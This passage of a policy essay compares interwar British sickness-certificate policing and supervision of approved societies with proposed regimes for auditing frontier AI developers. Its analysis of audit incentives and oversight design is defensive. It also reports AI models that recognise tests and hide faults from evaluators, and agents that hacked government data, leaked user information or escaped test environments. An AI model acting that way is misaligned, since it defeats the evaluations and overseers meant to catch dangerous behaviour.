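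Doctors also disliked policing claims. In 1928 the chairman of the York doctors' committee said that his profession did not see issuing certificates as "the main object of life". An AI auditor has less excuse for treating certification as a secondary duty, because its report is its only product.

Critics alleged that doctors signed sickness certificates for fear of losing patients, and the profession eventually agreed to make it slower for patients to switch doctors. In 1927 the doctors' conference accepted a rule change that delayed the registration of patients who switched. From March 1931, a patient could change doctor only once a quarter, after a month's notice. The long terms suggested earlier for AI auditors, which a developer could not cut short, would similarly limit how often a developer could switch auditors.

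### What counted as incapable of work

In 1913, according to Locke, the London Insurance Committee appointed six medical referees to investigate alleged malingering. The referees found 208 of 471 claimants, or 44 per cent, capable of work, but they did not support the societies' view that the doctors were complicit. Much of the trouble came from the definition of incapacity for work. A docker with a bad back could not unload ships but might have managed a desk job, and officials who tried to clarify the rule confused doctors further. AI auditors face the same difficulty with words such as "adequate" and "material".

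By February 1914 the government had set up a committee that included Sir Claud Schuster of the Insurance Commission. Its terms of reference, recorded in Hansard (1914), covered excessive "allowances by approved societies" as well as excessive claims on them. The government was therefore willing to consider that the societies that paid claims had been lax, and not only the doctors who signed the certificates.

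The argument revived in the 1920s. The Government Actuary reported that between 1921 and 1927 sickness claims rose by 51 per cent among men, 60 per cent among unmarried women and 106 per cent among married women. The societies blamed the doctors, whose negotiators blamed an ageing membership, a stronger sense of entitlement and the additional benefits, which made a claim worth more. Claims also rose during strikes, especially in mining areas, and the Treasury suspected kind-hearted doctors of certifying the unemployed as sick. Locke's more innocent explanation is that people who were out of work finally had time to see a doctor about ailments they had neglected. We can't tell from the totals which of these mattered most.

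Actuaries told the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance that sickness claims had run below the expected rate from 1919 to 1924, though some of the figures worried them. The Commission also heard much praise for the panel doctors' work in general, but it would not relax the rules on certificates. The British Medical Association had proposed that a patient on sick pay should need a certificate only every fortnight. Since the average claim lasted less than five weeks for men and no more than six for women, the Commission thought fortnightly certificates would let claimants choose for themselves when to go back to work.

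AI audits need an expiry date too. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. The Commission objected to a gap of two weeks between sickness certificates, whereas Illinois will allow a year between audits of AI companies that may change their systems within days.

### Regional medical officers

In 1920 the Ministry of Health made its own doctors, the regional medical officers, mainly responsible for investigating doubtful claims. The medical profession accepted this as preferable to investigation by the societies. In the financial year 1921–22, when the service covered only part of the country, the officers received 81,762 referrals, and 47,404 of the people referred attended (Hansard, 1922). The service became national the following year, and referrals rose from 165,719 in 1923 to 687,331 in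 1932, according to Hansard's *National Health Insurance*.

The table shows how these cases ended. The 1937 figures, from Hansard (1938), cover only referrals by approved societies in England and Wales, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Outcome of referral | 1923 | 1932 | 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim ended before the examination | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| Did not attend, other cases | 22% | 19% | 20% |
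| Examined, incapable of work | 44% | 38% | 38% |
| Examined, capable of work | 16% | 17% | 14% |

The officers found between 26 and 31 per cent of the people they examined capable of work. Many others gave up their claims once they had an appointment. Some were probably avoiding the examination, but Locke notes that others had already gone back to work, were waiting for a certificate to run out or felt too intimidated to attend.

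These figures do not show how many certificates were wrong overall, because societies referred the claims they suspected, not a random sample. By 1930 women made up a third of contributors and half of claimants, but two-thirds of referrals. Also, a person the officer found fit might have been ill on the day the doctor signed the certificate.

The checks were cheap. In 1937 they cost about £182,000 including claimants' travel, or just under 8s a referral, less than the 10s a man drew for one week's sickness under the original Act. The societies paid 1s 5d of each referral's cost from their administration allowance, and the minister paid the rest from money set aside for administering benefits. The Ministry published the results every year until the war (Hansard 1941). An AI regulator could likewise publish yearly results for re-examined audits without revealing any developer's secrets.

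### The doctor kept his fee

The regional medical officer's finding mainly affected the patient, but it did not stop sick pay automatically, because the society still made that decision. The Scottish Secretary told Parliament, in Hansard's *National Health Insurance*, that these officers were not supposed to recommend stopping a benefit.

The doctor who had signed the certificate usually received only advice. New regulations in 1930 were the first to require local doctors' committees to investigate colleagues who appeared careless with certificates. The Ministry could then withhold part of a doctor's pay. In 1931 officials grouped the committees into larger districts so members would not have to judge their close colleagues. The historian Norman Eder, whom Locke quotes, wrote that by August 1932 the Ministry had come to see all its efforts against lax certification as "cosmetic at best".

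Locke doesn't say how many doctors lost pay over certificates, but he does give figures for excessive prescribing, which the Ministry also policed. In 1930 officials investigated 1,885 doctors for it and cut the pay of 13, or about one in 145. If the odds were similar for certificates, a lenient doctor had little to fear. This may be why re-examination on such a scale didn't solve the problem, since it put claimants at risk but barely affected the doctors who certified them. Weak penalties are probably only part of the explanation, because the vague definition of incapacity would have caused disputes anyway.

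The Ministry had also learned that rewarding strictness could do harm. Until 1920, doctors in an area could share what was left of part of the local drug fund, up to 6d a patient. The Ministry abolished this payment partly because it encouraged unscrupulous doctors to prescribe too little. Paying an AI auditor for each fault it reported would similarly encourage it to pad its reports. A bonus for accuracy, as in the Gujarat experiment, avoids this but requires a second measurement to compare with the first.

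### When leniency does not pay

The chance of discovery in the earlier calculation has two parts: whether anyone re-examines the audit, and whether the re-examiner notices what is wrong with it. Let *s* be the share of audits that a regulator re-examines, *d* the chance that a re-examination detects a lenient report, *L* the auditor's loss if caught, and *G* its gain from leniency. Leniency does not pay if

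*s* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

If the regulator re-examines 5 per cent of audits and detects 80 per cent of the lenient ones it examines, a lenient auditor has a 4 per cent chance of being caught. To deter the auditor, the loss from being caught must then be more than 25 times the gain from leniency.

In the earlier example, an auditor with five clients gained $6 million on average by keeping one of them happy. At these odds, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $150 million to outweigh that gain. But the auditor's contracts were worth only $100 million over five years, so even the threat of losing its licence would not deter it. For that threat to work, the regulator would have to re-examine more than 7.5 per cent of audits, or more than 20 per cent if it detected only 30 per cent of the lenient reports it re-examined.

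If every audit is re-examined, with the same 80 per cent chance of detection, the loss need only exceed 1.25 times the gain, or $7.5 million. A regulator could impose a fine of that size without destroying one of the few firms able to do the work.

The formula also shows why the British checks were weak. The officers examined many people and had a reasonable chance of spotting a fit one, but *L* was close to zero for the certifying doctor, and no amount of re-examination could make up for that.

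### Why a small market needs every audit checked

Sampling works best when there are many cases to sample. At a re-examination rate of 5 per cent, a panel doctor who signed 500 certificates a year would have 25 of them checked, enough to show whether he was habitually lax. At the same rate, an AI auditor that completed five audits a year would have one checked every four years on average. If the regulator chose each audit for re-examination independently, the auditor would have a 36 per cent chance of going four years without a check. By the time a pattern emerged, its staff, its methods and the models it audited would all have changed.

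The practical answer is to re-examine every safety audit. If, hypothetically, an audit cost $4 million and re-examining it cost a quarter as much, the extra $1 million would be 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for companies of this size.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose something close to this, but only for part of the market. An oversight body would re-examine a random sample of finished evaluations, along with those that have the highest stakes and those that attract credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or declare it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.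 After serious or repeated failures, it could not take new work while the body reviewed its status. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the companies that funded it nor the original auditor could veto them. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations active in AI evaluation, which could gain from such a fund, but their scheme would also expose evaluators to penalties they do not face now. Every audit of a frontier developer is high-stakes, so the scheme would probably require re-examining all of them.

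In Britain, a society that suspected a bad certificate had a reason to refer it for checking, because the society was paying the claimant. The people endangered by a lenient AI audit don't know what the auditor saw, and no official acting for them loses money when an audit is lenient. AI audits should therefore be re-examined automatically, without anyone having to complain.

The second examiner also needs the first one's evidence. In Illinois, where a developer may forbid note-taking and officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report, the second examiner could be left comparing a redacted report with whatever documents the developer chose to produce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving the developer too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. It suggests rules for storing and reviewing notes,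 including escrow, in which a third party holds the material. That would protect secrets and preserve evidence of what the first auditor knew.

Finally, the re-examiner should not be a friend of the person under review. The doctors' committees had this difficulty when they covered small districts, and AI auditing has it because the field is so small. Kalkar and colleagues note that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. The regional medical officers at least had a different employer from the doctors they checked, which is an argument for having government staff do the re-examination even when private firms do the first audit.

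### Catastrophes too rare to count

Even a careful re-examination does not show whether an auditor's work makes anyone safer, and here the comparison with sickness insurance breaks down.

Sickness was common enough that actuaries could set an expected rate, compare it with hundreds of thousands of claims and notice within a few years that something had changed, even if they disagreed about the cause. Catastrophic AI failures are too rare for this method, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety, as the earlier comparison of two auditors showed. To be 95 per cent confident from the record alone that a developer's yearly risk was below 0.1 per cent, one would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Six companies would take five centuries to accumulate that record, and the original models would be long out of use by then.

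Kalkar and colleagues object to building the system around catastrophes because they think this neglects common harms. They would have auditors examine AI in actual use, such as a model that an employer uses to screen job applicants. Those harms happen often enough to be counted, so regulators could compare an auditor's conclusions with what happened to the applicants and learn within a year or two whether the auditor was any good.

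This would be a real gain for that kind of audit, but it would be weaker evidence of whether the same firm could judge a model's help with biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues themselves want an auditor's official status to cover only defined categories of work, because skill in one does not guarantee skill in another. For catastrophic risk, regulators have only indirect evidence of an auditor's quality.

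### Planted faults

When failures do not occur naturally, officials can create them, as in the earlier proposal to hide known faults in a test model and count how many each auditor found. Even ten faults would help distinguish good auditors from mediocre ones. A good auditor with an 80 per cent chance of finding each fault would find eight on average, while a mediocre one with a 50 per cent chance would find five, and would find eight or more only about 5 per cent of the time. With only three faults, the mediocre auditor would find all of them one time in eight, and the good auditor would do so only about half the time. These figures assume that the faults are equally difficult to find, which officials would have to work hard to achieve.

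An auditor that knows it is being tested will be more careful than usual. Forensic laboratories therefore sometimes include simulated cases in routine work, and Kalkar and colleagues recommend the same for AI evaluators where feasible. This will often be hard. A laboratory handles many samples and may not notice a fake one, but nobody can invent an entire frontier developer. Officials could instead plant a misleading log or an altered model version in a real audit. But the developer would have to co-operate, so it would know which part of the audit was the test and might tell an auditor it wanted to keep.

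Planted faults also test only for dangers officials have already thought of, so they are better for catching careless auditors than for identifying auditors who would notice new dangers.

### Incidents and government re-testing

Smaller failures happen more often than catastrophes, and several have occurred in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues mention AI agents that hacked into government data, swarmed into outside repositories and leaked users' information. In another such failure, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

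A regulator would learn more by checking, after each incident, whether the auditor had examined the safeguard that failed and what it had concluded than by simply counting incidents. Counts would mislead because a developer that looks for problems and reports them would make its auditor seem worse than one that does not, and because much of the information about how systems behave in use is never collected. Reviewing the last audit might show that the auditor made a reasonable judgement and was unlucky, or that it never looked at the test environment from which an agent escaped. The regulator could discover such an omission after a single incident.

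Governments can also repeat tests themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where uncertainty and harm to outsiders were greater. Aviation regulators help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. The study did not measure which arrangement worked best, but frontier AI resembles aviation more than radio devices in uncertainty and harm to outsiders.

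Officials have so far re-tested outside evaluations only occasionally. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that a network of evaluators in the European Union peer-reviewed third-party assessments at a workshop in 2025, and that the European Commission planned no more workshops. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outsiders may confirm developers' evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when it is appropriate.

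Few governments could repeat a frontier evaluation on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise and annotated data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Taking part in a joint test is therefore poor evidence that a government could check an auditor's work. To do so, the government would also need its own computing power and model access that the developer could not withdraw.

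### Published methods and the AEF-1 standard

Even if nobody can measure the results of audits, it is possible to check how auditors worked. Kalkar and colleagues want each auditor to record a plan before testing begins, with its questions, its methods and the exact version of the system, and to justify any later change. A re-examiner could then compare the plan with the report. The cut-price auditor in the previous section, which saved money by leaving out 3,000 hours of tests, would have to leave them out of the plan too, and an official could notice the omission before testing began.

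The same international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but full publication has drawbacks. Participants in a discussion described by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a tension between openness about methods and the danger of helping others reproduce harmful capabilities. Developers could also train a model to pass a test if they knew its details. It seems sensible to publish the general method and the results, but share the exact questions only with the re-examiner. Participants also pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, so two auditors can follow the same published method and get the same result even if it is a poor measure of danger.

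AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations by Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets minimum conditions for the evaluator's work. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need:

- freedom to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally a view of its internals;
- enough computing power to explore and repeat tests;
- enough time for a thorough assessment;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

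The standard also requires evaluators to be open about their methods. It is especially useful because anyone with the contract and the report can apply most of it without waiting for an accident. On this summary of AEF-1, for example, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, described earlier, would fail on access, because the researchers could not query the main model involved, and probably on control over scope and presentation. The comparison is a little unfair, since the investigation was an inquiry into an incident and not a standard evaluation, but applying the test still helps a reader judge how far to rely on the findings.

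An auditor could meet every one of these conditions and still be lenient. Adan and colleagues make a different criticism, that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. It can reveal that a developer has refused access, but it cannot make the developer grant it. Official auditors can face the same obstacle. Kalkar and colleagues recount that Michigan's Auditor General struggled to audit a state unemployment system because the agency that ran it depended on an outside developer for data and did not provide complete records in time. They would let an auditor report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer could not pass by withholding it. The regulator would have to treat that finding as a failure by the developer, or developers could still benefit from withholding evidence.

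Even an auditor with generous access may not be testing the version the company releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that verifying the match is not trivial. If the versions differ, a re-examiner who relied on the same supplied copy would repeat the first auditor's mistake.

### Models that recognise a test

A claimant knew when he was in front of a regional medical officer and could exaggerate his symptoms. Frontier models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and argues that it undermines the safety assessments required by the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers.

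A model that recognises tests and hides its faults also weakens re-examination. Suppose two teams each miss a given fault 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 50 per cent chance that the model recognises this kind of test and hides the fault from both teams, both will miss it 52 per cent of the time. Their agreement would look like confirmation that the fault was absent, without either team having been lenient or careless.

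The second team should therefore do more than repeat the first team's tests. It could examine the model's internals if the developer allows it, though the experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that this too can fail on kinds of deception the auditor has not met before. It could also read records of ordinary use, when the model had less reason to suspect an audit. Kalkar and colleagues list operational logs, complaints and incident records among the evidence an evaluator should be able to demand. These records show only what has already happened, and misbehaviour that occurs once in a million tasks may appear in only one entry.

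## Supervising the intermediaries: how state control grew

Checking an intermediary's work does little good unless somebody can act on the result. In 1911 the British state could audit an approved society or remove it from the scheme, but had few powers in between. Over the next seventeen years Parliament added some intermediate powers and cut the state's contribution. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give officials a lot of information about AI developers but only one clear penalty for an assessor that did its job badly.

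### Masters in their own house

According to the Royal Commission on National Health Insurance, the 1911 Act seemed to presuppose that the central government would supervise the scheme, but did not state it. Once the Insurance Commissioners had approved a society's rules, they had two main means of control. Treasury-appointed auditors checked that the society had spent its insurance money as the Act required, and the Commissioners could withdraw approval from a society that broke the Act. They also heard appeals in disputes between members and societies, and a society needed their consent to its plans for spending a surplus or making good a deficiency. The Commission concluded that Parliament had otherwise meant societies to be "masters in their own house".

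These powers did not apply to a society that obeyed the Act but was badly run. In 1913, the year after the scheme began, Parliament let the Commissioners withdraw approval for maladministration if this served the members' interests. In 1918 it made individual officers liable to penalties under the Friendly Societies Acts if they neglected their statutory duties.

The 1918 Act also changed how small societies shared their risks. The Royal Commission recorded that by the 1920s the scheme set aside five-ninths of a penny from each man's weekly contribution and two-fifths of a penny from each woman's. For a society of 1,000 men, that came to about £120 a year. At least seven-eighths of the money set aside went into the society's own contingencies fund, and the rest could go to a Central Fund for the whole scheme. A society with a deficiency used its own contingencies fund first. If it had fewer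 than 1,000 members and belonged to no association, it could then draw on up to half of what similar societies had left over. Societies could also form associations that pooled their contingencies funds.

Almost no societies needed this protection. The associations never had to use their main pooling power, and the four calls on the Central Fund at the first valuation totalled only £8,750. The Fund held more than £3.3 million at the end of 1924, though about half of that was liable to go towards the rising cost of medical care. The Commission recommended ending the associations' pooling powers, but years of large surpluses were a poor test of a safeguard against deficits.

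### What the Treasury's auditors could do

In their report for 1925, the auditors recorded reservations about 3,586 of 9,304 society accounts, or 39 per cent. An MP said in Hansard (1926) that this was double the figure for 1914. Neville Chamberlain, the health minister, replied that the sums were almost negligible. In 1924 the auditors had questioned £3,878 out of £19 million, and the 1925 figures were slightly better. The sums questioned come to roughly £1 for each account with a reservation, so most of the irregularities were probably paperwork errors.

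A few cases were more serious. Another question in Hansard (1927) cited an official report on a branch that had failed to give the auditors essential information for each year from 1920 to 1924. The same secretary had been in office throughout.

The auditors had little power over approved societies that misspent money. When a local Insurance Committee misspent money, the auditors could disallow the item and "surcharge" the people responsible, making them repay it, but they could only note a society's misspending in their report. The Ministry of Health, which had taken over from the Commissioners, then wrote to the society and asked it to repay the money or promise not to do it again. A Ministry witness told the Royal Commission that this usually worked, but that some societies refused.

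The acting head of the audit department defended the difference, arguing that a society's secretary usually made the decisions himself and had them ratified later, so nearly every surcharge would fall on him. The Commission rejected this argument because societies held the money in trust for their members under an Act of Parliament. It expected auditors to surcharge very rarely and thought the threat alone would do some good.

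Rhys Davies, an opposition MP, warned in Hansard's *National Health Insurance Bill* that the proposed surcharge would tempt officers to refuse doubtful claims, because they might have to repay the money out of their own pockets. Davies had an interest, as the secretary of an approved society with 36,000 members. But his warning fits the minority report's earlier complaint that auditors could find wrongful payments but not wrongful refusals. Surcharge would have made officers more afraid of making wrongful payments.

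### Penalties short of closure

The Ministry also wanted a way to deal with poor administration that did not justify closing a society to insurance business. The Royal Commission proposed three steps:

1. If there was reason to think a society badly run, the minister could hold an inquiry and require reforms.
2. If the society ignored a warning, he could reduce the amount it was allowed to spend on administration.
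3. If it still failed to improve, he could treat the case as maladministration and withdraw approval.

The administration allowance was about 4s 5d a member each year, which gave a society with 10,000 members roughly £2,200 to spend and one with 100 members about £22. A cut of 6d a member would cost the larger society £250. Officials had already told the Commission that some small societies could not hire competent officers on their allowance, so cutting it would hardly help them improve. The second step would mainly have pushed them to transfer their members to another society.

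Witnesses also suggested minimum sizes for societies that wanted to keep their approval. The Independent Order of Rechabites, a temperance friendly society, proposed 500 members, while the industrial companies' societies proposed 100,000. Only 24 societies in England had as many as 50,000 members, so the companies' minimum would have removed nearly all their competitors. If AI regulators ask how large a licensed firm ought to be, they should expect established auditors to suggest a minimum that would exclude smaller competitors.

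Many of the Commission's proposals went into the bill that became the National Health Insurance Act 1928. Davies counted 32 of the majority's 122 recommendations in it. The debates in the Commons and in Hansard (1928), for the Lords, show what happened to the main ones:

| Recommendation of 1926 | 1928 bill |
|---|---|
| Cut the administration allowance of a badly run society | Included |
| Let auditors surcharge improper spending | Included |
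| Create a mutual fund for people whom societies refused because of ill health | Included |
| Repeal the section under which societies gave money to charities and hospitals | Included |
| Pool part of the societies' surpluses | Left out |
| Make specialist medical care a right of every insured person | Allowed only as an additional benefit |
| Abolish the Insurance Committees | Left out |

Davies promised amendments to protect officers from surcharge, so the power Parliament enacted may have been milder than the one in the bill.

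The bill also extended control to dental and eye treatment, on which societies were by then spending about £4 million a year. The 1911 Act had set detailed conditions for medical care but none for these additional benefits, because nobody had expected them to become so important. A joint committee of dentists and societies had tried to settle terms by persuasion. Chamberlain wanted power to make its decisions binding on every society that offered dental benefit.

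Officials had influenced how societies spent their surpluses even before this. If a society planned to raise sick pay by more than 5s a week, the department pressed it to put a reasonable share into treatment instead. The Commission wanted this practice to continue but opposed a fixed legal limit because it thought members' wishes should decide the matter, subject to reasonable control.

By 1936 the law had become so scattered that Parliament replaced it with a single Act, which repealed all or part of 35 earlier enactments, including those for Northern Ireland.

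### The saving of 1926

The *Economy (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1926* also lowered the state's share of the cost of men's benefits from two-ninths to one-seventh (from about 22% to 14%), and set its share for women at one-fifth. The Act became law on 16 June but applied retroactively from 1 January. From 1927, it allowed up to 13s a year for each member entitled to medical care to be taken from the societies' benefit funds. This money paid for doctors and the Insurance Committees, and up to 3d of it went on the Ministry's own expenses.

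The government argued that the scheme was rich. In March it put the societies' surpluses at £65 million, of which they were due to spend £30 million on additional benefits over five years (Hansard, 1926). Critics accused the government of breaking a pledge to keep paying two-ninths. They had some grounds, since the government was changing one side of a bargain. According to the Royal Commission, the state had fixed its grant at two-ninths because workers' and employers' contributions were to bear the cost of the reserves for everyone insured at the outset.

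Societies with little or no surplus had the most to lose. The Commission had received an estimate that the new charges it was considering on the scheme's funds might push societies with about 10 per cent of all insured people into deficiency. Under the 1926 Act, if a society faced a deficiency, the Government Actuary worked out how much of it the Act had caused, and the minister could cover that part from central reserves.

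Davies told the Commons that the amount societies had available to invest fell from £8 million in 1925 to £1.5 million in 1926 and £200,000 in 1927. Cutting the state grant from two-ninths to one-seventh explains at most £2.4 million a year of this, because the scheme paid only about £30 million a year in benefits. The new medical charges began only in 1927, so most of the 1926 fall must have had other causes, such as the rise in sickness claims.

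In 1930 an MP put the loss to the societies' surpluses at £5 million a year or more. Arthur Greenwood, by then the health minister, agreed that the Act had reduced both grants and surpluses but said the figures were too high (Hansard, 1930). His Labour Party had opposed the cut, yet he would not promise to reverse it.

### Why control grew

Parliament probably gave officials their early powers because some societies had already shown they could not do the work. Concern about unfairness or public spending can't explain those powers. In 1913, when Parliament first let officials remove a society for maladministration, no society had yet had a valuation, so there were no surpluses and no unequal additional benefits to complain about. The Treasury's cut came thirteen years later.

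Most societies seem to have done it tolerably well. Witnesses told the Royal Commission that they worked with a "very fair standard of efficiency". But contributions were compulsory, and the Commission gave this as a reason for stricter supervision. A voluntary club could run itself badly if its members put up with it, but a society that held money taken from wages by law could not claim the same freedom, even if only a few societies abused it.

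Ministers wanted this control without full responsibility for the results. In 1927 an MP asked Chamberlain how far he would answer for the acts of a society working as the Ministry's agent. Chamberlain replied that societies were not properly described as agents (Hansard, 1927).

Unequal benefits drew many complaints but led to little state control. One witness warned the Commission of "grave and increasing discontent" if people who paid the same contribution as their neighbours kept getting less for it. The Commission proposed pooling part of the surpluses. Viscount Gage, speaking for the government in 1928, said that the minister would have liked to do this but that the societies were too firmly against it. Lord Cozens-Hardy thought they objected because the largest industrial companies' societies tended to have the largest surpluses, which attracted members who might buy the companies'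 other policies. He added that a government with an election in sight needed courage to oppose them.

### Whether the societies or the state had the upper hand

The historian Noel Whiteside doubts that the societies were so powerful. In *Private Agencies for Public Purposes* (1983), she argues that the societies could not resist subsidy cuts or new liabilities, and that ministers found it convenient to blame them for policies that came from the Treasury. In her account, the Government Actuary largely determined health insurance policy.

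Two details from the time support her. Davies, who sat on the council through which ministers consulted the societies, said nobody had asked the council about the cut in the grant. In 1930 an MP wanted a new law because a society could dispute the official findings on a deficiency but had no similar appeal over how much of its surplus it could spend.

Gage and Whiteside may both be partly right. The Treasury could reduce its own grant by passing an Act, even if the societies objected. Pooling would have moved money from strong societies to weak ones, and the strong ones had millions of members and a sales force in touch with them. The strong societies seem to have been able to protect their advantages over other societies, but they couldn't keep the state from taking the scheme's money. The government may also have cared less about pooling than Gage said, and been glad to have somebody to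 blame.

A second disagreement is about the regulation itself. Whiteside (1997), in *Regulating Markets*, concluded that the approved societies cost more than a state-run scheme would have. Beveridge had already criticised the duplication of offices and staff, and Whiteside added the cost of the central audit and valuation that the state needed to control so many separate bodies. Britain had no state-run scheme at the time for comparison, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the number of units made supervision a large job. Beveridge counted about 15,500 separate units in 1912 among the friendly societies with branches alone, and still about 5,700 in 1938.

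Others think the regulation itself did the harm. The Journal of Cultural Economy's *When the voluntary sector worked for the state* (2012) describes branch secretaries, most of them part-time, who had to keep nine account books and record 22 pieces of information about each member. In this view, the state turned sociable clubs into actuarial organisations and helped commercial companies grow at their expense. This resembles the argument, associated with the writer David Green, that state welfare displaced working-class mutual aid.

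Beveridge's membership figures fit part of this account. Friendly societies with branches, where the paperwork fell on local volunteers, declined, but gains by centrally run friendly societies offset most of the loss. Regulation may therefore have damaged local self-government more than friendly societies as a whole.

Both sides agree that the supervision was heavy but differ on whether it was avoidable, and Whiteside has the better case. Once the state had made contributions compulsory, it could hardly have let thousands of bodies spend them without an audit, though it could have relied on fewer bodies.

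### The same pressures on AI auditors

Under the laws of 2026, developers pay AI auditors, so the auditors handle no public money. A finance ministry would save nothing by cutting their fees, and there is no public fund to audit. But this would change if legislators created the compulsory levy discussed earlier. The Commission's argument for surcharge would then apply to AI auditors too, since they would be spending money collected by law for a public purpose. A large unspent balance might also tempt a government in need of savings, as the surpluses did in 1926. Legislators should therefore specify, in the law that creates such a fund, what happens to any money left over.

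Uneven quality is a stronger reason to expect more control. It probably led Parliament to act in 1913. Auditors in Illinois will start work without any official test of their ability. Since a weak AI auditor is hard to detect, the first public sign of one could be a serious accident, and legislators responding to it may take much larger powers than Parliament did.

Unfairness would work differently with AI auditors because members of the public receive no individual benefits from them to compare. But developers could compare how they were treated. A company that spent months correcting faults might discover that a competitor's auditor had ignored the same faults, and ask the state for uniform rules. The competitor would probably resist, as the societies with large surpluses resisted pooling.

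National security has no counterpart in the history of sickness insurance. Federal officials may have secret intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model, and private assessors may never see it. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay its public report on a model supplied to a customer in confidence for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security received the report. Over time, officials could learn things about a model that neither the public nor other developers' assessors know.

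Developers would also have to report critical incidents, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. Each report would give officials new information and, often, a reason to intervene.

### Powers over assessors in the FRONTIER Act

Illinois licenses no auditors, so it has no licence to take away. California's independent verification organisations (IVOs) will report on themselves each year, but their status is optional. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes much further. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

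- The plan on which it obtained the licence is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- It is no longer independent of the AI industry.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other duties under the act.
- Models it verified do not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a reason to list every weakness it can think of, since a recorded warning could save its licence. An officer afraid of surcharge had a similar reason to refuse doubtful claims. But the IVO would also want to keep its client. It could serve both aims by making dozens of minor recommendations while avoiding the one serious finding that would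 delay a release.

The bill sets no penalty for an IVO other than revocation, although a very large developer that broke its duties could pay up to $1 million a day. This resembles the British position in 1913, when officials could do little to a badly run society short of ending its approval. Revocation is mandatory, but only after the Under Secretary has made a finding, and an official who did not want to lose one of very few IVOs could avoid making one.

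The Under Secretary could fix this without a new law, because the bill calls for regulations on when an IVO must take "corrective action". Those regulations could copy the steps proposed in 1926, starting with an inquiry and required reforms. The second step, cutting the IVO's fee, would need to change because it would save the developer money for having hired a poor assessor. A ban on taking new clients would be better.

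Other provisions would give officials early warning. Suppose that on 1 March an IVO decides that its earlier favourable finding about a developer no longer holds. It must report this to the Under Secretary and the developer by 8 March. If it reports on 8 March, the developer has until 15 March to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has until 22 March at the latest to judge whether that is enough. By 29 March the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the IVO's opinion.

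The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check whether a developer had made the recommended corrections, or look into a change in risk. This power would provide a legal basis for the re-examination discussed in the previous section. However, a licensed IVO would still do the work, and the bill does not require it to be a different IVO from the first.

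If an IVO concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and consult the Under Secretary, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model. Britain's health ministers had no comparable power, because a badly run society could harm its own members but was no danger to the public.

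### Few documents and few experts

The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to pay technical staff more than ordinary civil servants. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years for the agency that would have done much of this work. The office could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, not of supervising IVOs.

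Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on developers' safety frameworks, on the licensing of IVOs and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The office would also need secure systems for receiving reports of incidents and of catastrophic risk. Federal rules normally go through a period of public comment, so the deadline would be hard to meet even with an experienced staff.

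The routine work would be lighter. Suppose all six companies that promised the White House an audit counted as very large developers. Each year they and their IVOs would have to produce at least these documents:

| Document | Minimum per developer | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| IVO's assessment report | 2 | 12 |
| Developer's response to the assessment | 2 | 12 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | 4 | 24 |
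| Compliance audit | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 54 |

The developer and the Under Secretary could agree on a different timetable for the summaries of internal risk.

Britain's auditors dealt with more than 9,000 accounts in a year. Fifty-four documents would not need a large department, but each would be far harder to judge than a friendly society's cash book. If four specialists spent six weeks on each of the twelve assessment reports, that would take 288 weeks of specialist time, about a year's work for six or seven people. This workload is invented, and it leaves out incidents, licence applications and any tests the office ran itself. Still, it suggests that finding people with the right skills would be a bigger problem than the number of staff needed. Developers and IVOs would be competing for the same people and would probably pay more.

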